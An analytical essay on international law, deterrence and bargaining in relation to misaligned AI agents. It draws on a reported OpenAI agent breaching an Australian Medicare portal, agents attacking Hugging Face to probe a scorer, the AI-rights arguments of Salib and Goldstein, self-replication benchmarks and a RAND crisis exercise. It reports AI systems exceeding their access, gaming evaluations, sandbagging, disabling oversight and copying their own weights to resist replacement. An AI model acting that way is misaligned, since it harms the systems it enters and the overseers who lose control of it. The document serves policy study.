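A *countermeasure* is an otherwise unlawful step that a victim state takes to make a responsible state obey the law again. It must not be a punishment, and the victim normally has to demand an end to the breach first, although it may act at once if its rights would otherwise be lost. Countermeasures require a responsible state, so the hospital's government can't use them over a company's agent unless the company's home state has itself broken the law, for example by ignoring its due diligence duty. If that state denies that the duty exists, the victim risks breaking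 the law itself by taking countermeasures.

According to the Commission's commentary, a state that takes countermeasures also does so at its own risk, so it is responsible if it has the facts wrong. In the earlier invented example of a false flag, investigators gave a state operation a probability of 78%. A government that broke into the suspected state's networks on that evidence would have about a one in five chance of having broken the law against an innocent country.

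*Necessity* fits a misaligned agent better because it depends on the danger, whether or not anyone is at fault. In 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, an oil tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground off Cornwall outside British waters. After other efforts failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. The Commission later cited the case as an example of necessity. Nobody had to show that Liberia had done anything wrong, and no state protested.

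The abandoned agent resembles the tanker. If it were deleting hospital records across a country and its operator could not be found, the government might lawfully disable the foreign server it was using. Breaking in must be the only way to stop the harm, so a plea of necessity would fail if the host government would disconnect the server after a telephone call. If the same server ran an ambulance service, disabling it might seriously harm an essential interest of the host state, which necessity does not permit. A government also can't plead necessity if it contributed to the situation, and even if the plea succeeds, it may have to pay for the damage it does. An agent that is only copying waiting times would almost certainly not pose a grave enough danger.

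A state may use force in *self-defence* only after an armed attack or, in many governments' view, when one is imminent. The ICJ distinguishes an armed attack from lesser uses of force by its "scale and effects". Marques argues that intention therefore matters little, and that cyber operations should be judged by their consequences. Most of the *Tallinn Manual* lawyers agreed that an intrusion can be an armed attack even if the attacker did not intend such serious damage. But in the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the ICJ gave weight to whether a missile and mines had been aimed specifically at the United States. Under these authorities, it would be hard to decide whether a military AI agent that killed patients by mistake had carried out an armed attack.

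If the agent belongs to a company, it is also disputed whether anyone other than a state can commit an armed attack. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States and several allies claimed a right to use force against armed groups in countries that are unwilling or unable to stop them. Other governments reject this claim, and the ICJ's decisions have given it little support. Its supporters developed it for groups that intended to kill. Extending it to justify bombing a data centre because a company's software was looking for waiting times would be a large step, and force would be hard to justify as necessary if the company was willing to switch the agent off.

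Lawyers have also long disagreed about whether a state is responsible when it uses force in self-defence because it wrongly believes it is under attack. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The United States called the shooting self-defence, and in 1996 agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal responsibility. Some lawyers think that an honest and reasonable mistake should excuse the state. Others reply that a state has no right of self-defence without a real attack, and that the victims of its mistake should not bear the loss.

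In *Oil Platforms* the ICJ required the United States to prove that Iran had actually attacked it, and found the evidence about one mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". This ruling favours the stricter view. Payments such as the one to the Iranian families don't settle the argument, because states make them for both lawful and unlawful attacks, as Pacholska notes. Good faith might therefore not excuse a government that mistook an attack by a company's AI agent for one by a state and responded with force.

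### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that this was part of an internal evaluation of the agent's abilities. The agent first tried to get unpublished data from one Australian health agency and failed. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a portal with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent broke in when the portal refused some of its requests. The case closely resembles that of the agent looking for waiting times.

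Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports a breach that it describes as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records.

Australia's leaders learned of the breach three months after it happened. OpenAI discovered it on 11 August, after 54 days, in a review begun after the Hugging Face intrusion. It told no one in Australia until 10 September, 30 days later, when it emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. According to government papers in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, staff noticed the email about 36 hours later. On 15 September they confirmed the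 weakness, informed the country's signals intelligence agency and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach a few days later and complained to Sam Altman about the delay. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, admitted that the company's response "was not good enough" and said it had wanted to understand more facts first. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then the company had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, including some that was not public.

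On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review that it has not published in full. It plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report incidents quickly or refusing independent checks, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* expects the legislation in 2027. The headlines go further than the recommendation, which is that the government should "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

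### Could the United States be responsible?

On the public facts, the breach is not attributable to the United States. OpenAI is a private company, and no public evidence shows that it was using government authority or that an American agency ordered, directed or controlled the test. The US government has also not adopted the breach as its own.

The second part of a claim, the breach of an obligation, would also be hard to establish. The most obvious obligation is to respect Australia's sovereignty. Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation can break. Governments that accept such a rule disagree about how much an intruder must do to violate it, and many look for damage, loss of function or interference with government work. The agent copied some files and left a small file behind. The portal went offline only because Australian officials switched it off as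 a precaution three months later. If a human American spy had done the same thing, lawyers would disagree about whether it was illegal under international law.

Due diligence is the more promising basis for American responsibility, but it fails because of timing. American officials had a duty to stop the agent only if they knew about it or had good reason to know. Even OpenAI didn't know until August, long after the intrusion had ended.

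Australia could use one document in a later case, a letter that State Attorneys General (2026) sent to OpenAI on 4 August 2026 about the Hugging Face intrusion. They warned that the company's "inability to control" dangerous products might pose an imminent risk to people in their states. Under Article 4, officials of a country's regions are organs of the country, so Australia could fairly argue that the United States knew what the attorneys general knew. The letter came 47 days too late for the Medicare breach. But if another OpenAI agent damaged a foreign hospital after that date, the United States could not easily claim that nobody in authority had seen the danger. It could still deny that the duty exists, or argue that a general warning is not knowledge of a particular operation.

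If an American intelligence agency had commissioned the test and told OpenAI to try foreign government websites, the break-in could be attributable to the United States under Article 8. If American officials had learned in June that the agent was still inside the portal and had done nothing, Australia could at least argue that the United States had breached its duty of due diligence, provided the harm was serious. The harm would be serious if the agent had stopped Medicare from paying for treatment, but probably not if it had only read some file names.

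Australia therefore had few lawful options against the United States, though it also needed few. It could not take countermeasures without a responsible state, and it could not invoke necessity because the danger had already passed. It could still act against the company under Australian law, but that proved difficult too. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

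One accepted recommendation is to consider an offence of failing to prevent an AI model's harmful conduct. A company would commit it by not taking reasonable steps, even if no one there knew of the break-in. This is close to due diligence, but the duty would fall on the company, and Australia would not need the United States to agree that it exists.

Faster reporting could also strengthen a future claim against a state. If OpenAI had told Australia about an agent that was still active, Australia could have passed the details to the US government the same day. American officials would then have known which company to call, so not calling it would have been their own choice.

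## Can a misaligned system be deterred or bargained with as a state can?

After the Medicare breach, Australia could threaten OpenAI with penalties, but it had no way of threatening the agent. Governments rely on threats against each other all the time. *Deterrence* means preventing an act by making its expected cost to the actor exceed its expected gain. A threat deters if:

*p* × *C* > *G*

Here *p* is the chance that somebody identifies and punishes the actor, *C* is what the actor loses from the punishment, and *G* is what the actor expects to gain.

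Suppose a foreign intelligence service expects to gain 20 units from the hospital's records, and its government would lose 100 from sanctions. If the chance of punishment is 30%, the expected loss is 30 and the attack isn't worthwhile. If the service can hide well enough to lower that chance to 10%, the expected loss falls to 10 and the attack becomes worthwhile. These figures are the attacker's estimates, so a government that would certainly retaliate can still fail to deter an attacker who doubts that it will.

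### What a threat needs in order to work

Deterrence requires that the defender can identify the actor, and that the actor has something to lose, believes the threat, and will be safe if it complies. States usually meet these requirements well enough.

It can be hard to prove that a government was behind an attack, but the government will probably still exist when investigators finish, so it has to consider that it could be punished years later. An agent's run may be over before anyone investigates. By the time OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach, there was probably no running agent left to punish. It is also unclear what would count as punishing an agent. A developer could delete the copy that broke in or retrain the whole model, but retraining would mostly affect copies that had done nothing.

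Retraining may well prevent the next break-in, but that isn't deterrence. A penalty during training changes the system directly, whereas a threat works only if the system considers the penalty when choosing what to do.

A state can lose trade, territory and secret tools, but what a misaligned system can lose depends on its goal. An agent told to fill in a table could lose the chance to finish, so a threat of shutdown might influence it even if it has no fear of death. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026), gives some evidence for this. It describes experiments in which researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. The models made deliberate mistakes, tried to disable their oversight, and copied what they believed were their own weights to other servers. But a system that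 can be influenced by the threat of shutdown also has a reason to prevent the shutdown.

Governments make threats believable by carrying out earlier ones or by making public promises that would be embarrassing to break. A threat can reach a model only through its training or the text it is working from. An agent that summarizes its own history could also leave the threat out, as happened with the rules in the Tencent experiment. A model that treats its situation as a test may also treat the hospital and the punishment as imaginary.

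The last requirement is that the threatened party expects to be safe after complying. The economist and deterrence theorist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a threat has to come with this assurance. Someone will obey a gunman's order to stop only if they expect to live after stopping. States can usually offer this assurance. A developer has more difficulty because, in Salib and Goldstein's example, a model whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. The owner therefore has a reason to replace the first model even if it has behaved perfectly.

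### Threatening a system that expects shutdown anyway

Suppose that continuing to run is worth *V* to a system, and that breaking into the hospital would gain it *G*. Let *q* be the chance of shutdown if it obeys and *r* the chance if it breaks in. Retraining counts as shutdown here if it would erase the system's goal. Obeying is worth (1 − *q*) × *V*, while breaking in is worth *G* + (1 − *r*) × *V*. Obeying is therefore better only if:

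(*r* − *q*) × *V* > *G*

With *V* at 100 and *G* at 10, the results are:

| Chance of shutdown if it obeys | Chance of shutdown if it breaks in | Extra loss from breaking in | Does the threat work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 80 | Yes |
| 85% | 90% | 5 | No |
| 95% | 100% | 5 | No |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | No |

In the third row, the developer catches and shuts down every system that breaks in, and the threat still fails because obeying makes so little difference to what happens to the system. The economist George Stigler argued similarly that if the penalty for a minor assault is death, the law gives the attacker no further reason not to commit murder. Salib and Goldstein apply this to AI and conclude that fines or criminal penalties would add no deterrence for a system that already expects to be shut down.

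A milder outcome for systems that comply would help with deterrence and bargaining. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) distinguish a switch that destroys a system from one that suspends it and stores its weights and current state. They are responding to Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Harari, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark, who worry that AI rights would make it harder to shut down dangerous systems. Alexander and Simon argue that American law already allows reversible restrictions on people for public safety, such as quarantine, and could allow an AI to be suspended even if it counted as a person. They don't propose rights for current systems.

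In the second row of the table, suppose an obedient system faces an 85% chance of suspension rather than deletion, and loses only 20 units if suspended because it expects to run again. Obeying is then worth 83, while breaking in, with a 90% chance of deletion, is worth 20, so the threat of deletion now easily deters it from breaking in. But the system has to believe that somebody will restart it, and an agent whose survey is due on Friday may lose as much from suspension as from deletion. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of the models it releases publicly. This is a step towards such an assurance, although storing a model does not commit the company to running it again.

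These calculations also assume that the system will behave better if it expects a penalty. The agents that broke into Hugging Face expected a scorer to penalise them, and responded by attacking the company to find out how the scorer worked.

The people responsible for the agent are much easier to deter than the agent itself. A company has money and a reputation to lose, its managers will hear about threats and punishments, and it can usually avoid punishment by taking precautions. The same is true of a ministry deciding whether to release a military agent. Threatening these organizations won't influence an agent that has already escaped, but it may lead them to contain the next one.

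### Why states fight when a bargain would cost less

Wars destroy lives and property, so there is usually some agreement that both sides would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one.

In an example from Salib and Goldstein, two sides dispute resources worth 100. A war would destroy resources worth 20, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40 from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than 40, such as an equal split.

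One explanation for the failure is private information. A government knows more about its own strength and determination than its rival does, and it has a reason to exaggerate both. If both sides in the example think they have a 70% chance of winning, each expects 56 from war, so no division of 100 can satisfy both.

In some ways, developers know more about their models than governments know about their rivals, because developers can run thousands of tests on a model and examine its internal workings. But a model may hide its abilities in a test, and it has trouble judging what people intend. Developers often test models with invented stories, such as the emails about the executive's affair in Anthropic's experiment, so a model that has learned about these tests has good reason to doubt a genuine offer.

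Another explanation is that one side can't commit itself to keeping a bargain, which is most dangerous when that side's power is growing. Suppose that humans and an AI system are equally strong today, but next year the AI will have a 90% chance of winning. It could then expect 72 from fighting, so it would accept no agreement that left humans more than 28. The AI might promise today to leave them half, but nothing would force it to keep that promise next year. Humans can expect 40 if they attack now, so they may choose to fight early rather than wait, even though both sides would prefer a reliable promise to fighting now.

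The commitment problem is probably worse with AI systems than with states. Treaties normally bind later governments, but one version of a model can't bind the next, which its developer may train to behave differently. Developers also have trouble binding themselves, since a company can change its retraining policy at any time. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, reports that Goldstein considers both information failures and commitment problems unusually likely between humans and AI.

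The third cause of war Fearon considered is a stake that can't be divided, such as a throne or a holy site. He doubted that this explains many wars, because governments can usually offer something else in compensation. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that such cases are also commitment problems. Two sides that can't divide a city could toss a coin for it, and each would do better on average than by fighting, but the loser might refuse to hand the city over.

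People and an AI system can easily divide computing power and money, but they may not be able to divide the system's goal, since a developer can't half erase a goal it considers dangerous. A developer replacing a model could let the old one run for a few hours a day alongside the new one, but the old model would have to trust the developer not to end the arrangement later.

None of these causes explains why the agent broke in to get the hospital's waiting times. No negotiation had failed, because the agent never asked for an agreement. The hospital might have sold it the figures for a small fee or given them away. A company can make such an agreement possible by giving its agent a budget and telling it to ask.

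### Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights

Salib and Goldstein are concerned with future systems that can do most human work, make long-term plans and pose a serious threat to people who try to control them. They argue that humans and such systems would by default be in a *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. They give these illustrative payoffs, with the AI's first:

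| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, which includes shutting the AI down or retraining it, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if both had held back.

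Giving AI systems a right not to be deleted might change this. Salib and Goldstein suppose that humans would then exploit an obedient AI rather than destroy it, for a payoff of 1,500 to the AI and 3,500 to humans. Obeying would then be better for the AI than fighting. But this result depends on the payoffs assumed. If a successful one-sided attack were worth 3,999 rather than 5,000, humans and an obedient AI would have only 3,999 to share. The AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, and humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it, which together exceed the total available. An AI might also expect humans to withdraw the right once it became too burdensome to keep.

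Their own proposal is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage. They don't think a contract between the two sides not to attack each other would work, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small deals, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine design. If each deal is worth 3 units to each side, 1,667 of them are worth 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack. Trading would then be better than attacking, as long as the other side also kept trading.

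This wouldn't make cooperation certain. If either side expected an attack, it would still do better to attack first. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) also considers it as a model of relations between humans and AI, but warns that a single-turn game is too simple. Salib and Goldstein think that legal rights would help by showing each side that the other expects to cooperate.

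Their calculation leaves out impatience, which they say would in general only increase the number of deals needed. But with enough impatience, no number of deals is enough. If each deal is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 / *d*, which is more than 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.06%. At 0.1%, the whole series is worth 3,000, so attacking is better.

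The chance that the relationship will end has the same effect as impatience. With one deal a day, a rate of 0.06% a day is about 20% a year, so trade would fail to keep the peace if the AI thought its chance of being replaced within the year was higher than that. The payoffs are illustrative, and larger gains from each deal would allow more impatience. But the example shows that contracts do little for a system that expects its developer to retire it soon. It would also need protection against replacement, which again raises the problem of whether it can believe the developer's promise.

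### What happens if the AI no longer needs people

A more familiar objection is that humans will eventually have nothing to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply with the economic idea of *comparative advantage*. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could perhaps do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of work. She does better to pay an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. Similarly, an AI that is better than people at everything might still pay them to look after its machines and use its computing power for something more valuable.

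They admit that this depends on what the AI is short of. If it is short of computer chips, it isn't competing with people, who don't need chips to live, but if it is short of energy, it may prefer to take the energy that keeps people alive.

Mohseni's model makes the limit more precise. Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, so people need only a quarter of them to be as well off as before AI. Suppose also that this quarter is enough to maintain the labour and institutions on which the AI depends. An AI that cares nothing for people will leave them that quarter only if it produces more with their help and the other three quarters than it could alone with all the resources. Trade can therefore leave both sides better off if the AI working alone would produce less than 75% of its full output, but not if it would produce more.

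This threshold doesn't depend on how capable the AI is, which supports Salib and Goldstein's claim that a very capable AI might still have reason to trade. But Mohseni assumes that more capable systems will also need people less. Once an AI doesn't need people at all, they can keep their quarter only if they can credibly threaten to destroy more than a quarter of its output. People would then be relying on deterrence again, which gets harder as the AI's output grows because the same damage destroys a smaller share of it. Mohseni concludes that trade can't replace alignment.

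*Against Coercion* (2026) is more optimistic. It proposes that an AI should own its weights and the computing resources it needs, and argues that self-interest would keep the AI from abandoning the agreement once it had these rights. This is plausible while the AI still needs people or has something to fear from them, but Mohseni expects those conditions to disappear.

Rights could also make AI systems more dangerous, because a system that owned property could buy computing power and political influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights matter only for systems of intermediate power, because people can control weaker ones anyway and much stronger ones wouldn't need to bargain. They expect conflict with intermediate systems if those systems have no rights, so granting rights could at worst postpone it. But they accept that the delay might make the conflict harder for people to win, so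 they would forbid these systems to invest in weapons or to improve their own abilities without human oversight. A court could fine a system for breaking these rules, since it would have property to lose.

This reply depends on the prediction that conflict is otherwise almost certain. If developers could control a system for another ten years without giving it rights, they might use that time to align it better. Salib and Goldstein make a good case that threats alone won't work against a system that expects to be replaced. Their case for letting it own property is weaker, because ownership could strengthen a system that people might have controlled in other ways.

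### Pauses help with states but not with copies

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States announced a naval blockade and left the Soviet Union several days to respond. Soviet ships stopped or turned back before reaching it. When a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba, apparently without Moscow's approval, President Kennedy decided not to retaliate immediately. The governments used the time to agree that the Soviet Union would remove its nuclear missiles from Cuba and the United States would not invade. Both sides could recognise a threshold, see that the other had held back, and change their plans.

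An unattended AI agent may not notice when a government expels diplomats or puts its forces on alert. If the government of the hospital's country did either, an agent collecting waiting times would probably carry on as before. It also won't escalate to protect its reputation or satisfy its allies. Defenders can disconnect it without worrying about humiliating it, although it may look for another way in.

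But the automatic retaliation agent, which Dubber and Lazar call a "cyber dead hand", might strike a country that had done nothing if an accident cut its connection. The government that deployed it might then have no way of telling it to wait.

The greatest danger in pausing is that an agent may be able to copy itself. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 50 copies of an agent are loose and that their number doubles every 12 hours. Two governments that suspect each other agree to do nothing for 48 hours while they investigate. This would be a sensible way to calm an ordinary dispute, but it allows four doublings:

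50 × 2⁴ = 800

By the end of the pause, the number of copies has grown sixteenfold, from 50 to 800. If defenders can remove 100 copies every 12 hours, they could have removed all 50 at the start. After the pause, they would remove 100 of the 800, and the remaining 700 would double to 1,400. The governments should therefore pause their retaliation but keep removing copies, and they may have to help each other if some copies are on the other side's computers.

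### How well can AI systems copy themselves?

The example assumes an ability that AI systems have only partly shown. In 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai told two openly available models to make working copies of themselves. Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 in 9 of 10. But each model already had access to the computer that held its weights, and neither had to get past serious defences or find another computer to run on.

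The British AISI tested more of the necessary steps in RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups published in 2025. The tasks include getting money and computing power, copying weights out of a protected system, and keeping a copy running. The best of the five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the groups. On the hardest versions, this fell to nine groups. The models could rent servers and write programs that spread by themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would last. AISI concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat.

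In December 2025 AISI reported that success rates in its replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60%, but it still thought a real-world attempt was unlikely to succeed. A 60% success rate on separate tasks can overstate an agent's ability to replicate, because replication needs every step to work. An agent with a 60% chance at each of five independent steps would complete all five only about 8% of the time. It could try again after a failure, but each attempt would give defenders another chance to notice.

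These measurements predate the agents that broke out of tests in 2026, which were much better at hacking. The 2026 incidents don't settle the question either. OpenAI started the 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face case itself, so their number isn't evidence of how fast they could multiply.

Size also limits how fast a model can replicate. Sending a copy of a very large model can take hours or weeks, and the copy then needs a server with enough expensive AI chips to run it. It is therefore hard to imagine the largest models doubling in number every 12 hours unless they had taken over well-equipped data centres. This is easier to imagine for small models that run on ordinary machines, although these are usually less capable.

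### Deterring a state from building dangerous AI

If it is hard to deter an AI system, governments might instead deter each other from building one that nobody can control. The best-known proposal of this kind is *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could destroy the other in return.

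Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate its rivals by building superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks) can expect them to sabotage the project. They might secretly damage its training runs or, in an extreme case, bomb its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals would have a reason to do this whether or not the state kept control of its superintelligence, because the state could use it to threaten their survival, and the AI could threaten everyone if the state lost control of it.

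The threat targets the government, which has something to lose and can comply by slowing down. It works mainly by making the government's project less likely to succeed. Suppose the project costs 10 units and has a 60% chance of gaining 100, so the government expects a net gain of 50. If rivals could stop it nine times out of ten, the chance of success would fall to 6% and the government would expect to lose 4. If they could stop it only half the time, the government would still expect to gain 20 and would go ahead.

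Much of the criticism is about whether sabotage would be reliable enough. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that rivals would have trouble seeing how far a project had got, and that a government could recover from sabotage and continue. Iran recovered after earlier sabotage, replacing the roughly 1,000 uranium-enrichment centrifuges that the Stuxnet software reportedly wrecked. A nuclear power, by contrast, can be fairly sure what its missiles would do to a city.

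It is also unclear when rivals should act. Unlike a nuclear explosion, which is unmistakable, an AI project becomes dangerous gradually, and two governments may disagree about when it has become too dangerous. A government may wait too long for certainty, or act early and attack a harmless project. In a reply to their critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argued that deterrence can work without perfect information, as it did during the Cold War.

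The most serious objection is that the sabotage could itself start a war. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, questions the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence succeeds if nobody uses the weapons, but MAIM may require a state to attack a rival that hasn't attacked anyone. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the LessWrong forum, applies Fearon's argument to the AI race. It considers pre-emptive war a significant risk, mainly because a state about to gain a decisive advantage can't convincingly promise not to use it.

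Hendrycks and colleagues recognise some of these dangers. They recommend that governments agree in advance on which actions would bring which responses, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside the centres. These measures would make MAIM safer, but they wouldn't remove the incentive to strike early. Greater openness would be useful even without a threat of sabotage.

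MAIM also makes misaligned agents more dangerous to relations between states. If governments expect rivals to sabotage their AI projects, they will watch for break-ins at their own laboratories. An agent that entered a foreign laboratory to look for test answers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, could look like the start of that sabotage. The threat of sabotage, which was meant to restrain the laboratory's government, would then give that government a reason to retaliate for an attack nobody had ordered.

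## What happens when a government cannot tell who attacked it?

A government under attack may have to choose its response before investigators can say whether a state, a criminal group or a misaligned agent is responsible. In 2025 RAND ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times, each time putting a different group of officials and analysts in this position. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes what the participants wanted to do and what they lacked.

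### The Robot Insurgency exercise

The participants played members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the national security adviser. Each run took two hours and needed no preparation. The scenario was set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like that of 2025.

In the first turn, participants learned that a cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the systems that control water and power across the United States. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and a fictional intelligence assessment described similar attacks in other countries. Nobody knew who was behind it. The options included shutting down digital systems and taking military action against states that might be involved.

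In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories. Nobody knew what they wanted, and they didn't communicate.

Fifty people took part: seven current or former principals, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth run had worked in government, while the third run had one such person and 11 analysts.

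### Responses that rule each other out

In every run, the participants argued about who had carried out the attack, especially whether China had. Almost everything else depended on their answer, including whether they saw China as an enemy or a partner.

| Suspected attacker | Response that participants favoured | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt China elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
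| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| An AI agent that nobody controls | Lock down networks quickly, before the agent spreads | Necessary partner |

The participants thought they could not do all of this at once. If the United States mobilised its forces near Taiwan, China would probably not open its networks to American investigators the same week. Asking China for help is also risky if China is the attacker, because the request would reveal which American systems are failing and how little the US government knows.

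The order in which the government acts also matters. If it asks for help first and later learns that China was responsible, it has lost time and perhaps the advantage of surprise. If it mobilises first and later learns that an AI agent was responsible, it needs help from a country it has just threatened, and the agent has had another week to spread.

Participants also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming. When they couldn't find out, they leaned towards more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive steps. They worried that China or another state might take advantage of the crisis, and asked for ways to deter this. This is reasonable, but forces on alert to deter an opportunistic state look much like forces preparing to attack.

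### After the disclosure

Once they knew that AI agents were responsible, participants in all four runs considered cooperation with China vital. They wished the two governments had already set up a back channel for such an emergency. (The American government announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026.)

The participants also wanted to fight back but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over an area. Such a weapon would stop the agents on the machines it hit, but it would also disable the electronics that nearby hospitals rely on. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then because the agents had spread so far.

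One group also noticed that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet systems that the government would need to coordinate its response. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree on whether civilians should destroy machines that might be dangerous. Some participants saw this as civil defence, while others feared that people would smash equipment the country needed to recover.

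### What the exercise leaves out

The exercise was easier than a real crisis in one way, because RAND told the participants after a week who was responsible, whereas OpenAI took 54 days to discover the Medicare breach. Investigators in a real crisis might also disagree and give the government only a probability.

Nobody played China, so the participants could assume, unchallenged, that it would cooperate once asked or would see a mobilisation as a response to the attack. Four two-hour discussions also can't show how ministers behave after several days without sleep.

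The outcome isn't evidence of how likely such an attack is, since RAND wrote the scenario to involve loss of control. Smith and colleagues changed the scenario slightly between runs and took their findings from observers' notes rather than from votes. They don't report how many participants wanted to retaliate against China in the first turn. They plan to run the exercise again with additions such as a rapid attribution tool, which could show whether better evidence changes the decision.

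The exercise does establish fairly well that four separate groups of people with relevant experience found the responses incompatible. That finding depends more on the structure of the problem than on the details of the story.

In another RAND exercise, Cyber Surprise, the rival was China. A group facing a known rival can debate how firmly to respond, what to threaten and what to offer. Participants could not sensibly have that debate in the first turn of Robot Insurgency, because there might have been no government to threaten.

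### How sure must a government be before it retaliates?

Suppose the hospital's government has to choose between retaliating against the state it suspects and containing the damage while asking that state for help. The following costs are invented:

| | A state did it | An agent did it |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliate | 20 | 100 |
| Contain and ask for help | 40 | 10 |

Retaliation carries a loss of only 20 if a state launched the attack, because it may stop the next one. The loss is 100 if an AI agent launched it, because the government has attacked an innocent country and the agent is still running. Containment carries a loss of 40 if a state was responsible, partly because a government that does not retaliate may find the next attack harder to deter.

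If *p* is the probability that a state did it, retaliation is cheaper on average when:

20*p* + 100(1 − *p*) < 40*p* + 10(1 − *p*)

This simplifies to 110*p* > 90, so the government should retaliate only if *p* is above about 82%. A government that thinks a state is twice as likely as an agent to be responsible puts *p* at about 67%, so it should not retaliate. In the earlier invented false-flag example, investigators put the probability of a state operation at 78%, which is also below the threshold.

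The threshold depends on two differences. Let *W* be the extra cost of retaliating when an agent did it, which is 100 − 10 = 90. Let *H* be the extra cost of holding back when a state did it, which is 40 − 20 = 20. Then:

threshold = *W* / (*W* + *H*)

Changing the stakes can move it a long way:

| Change to the example | *W* | *H* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 20 | 82% |
| The suspected state has nuclear weapons, so retaliating by mistake costs 500 | 490 | 20 | 96% |
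| The state would soon strike again, so holding back costs 110 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| The government only imposes sanctions, which cost 30 whoever did it | 20 | 10 | 67% |

The third row may explain why RAND's participants became more aggressive when they feared further attacks. But an agent can strike again too, and retaliating against a state won't stop it. If the agent did another 70 units of damage while the government was retaliating, *W* would rise to 160 and the threshold would return to 64%. Fear of another attack is therefore a much better reason to retaliate if the government has some evidence that a state is planning it.

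The last row suggests that a government with weak evidence should prefer a mild response. It needs less certainty to impose sanctions than to launch missiles, and it can lift sanctions if it turns out to be wrong.

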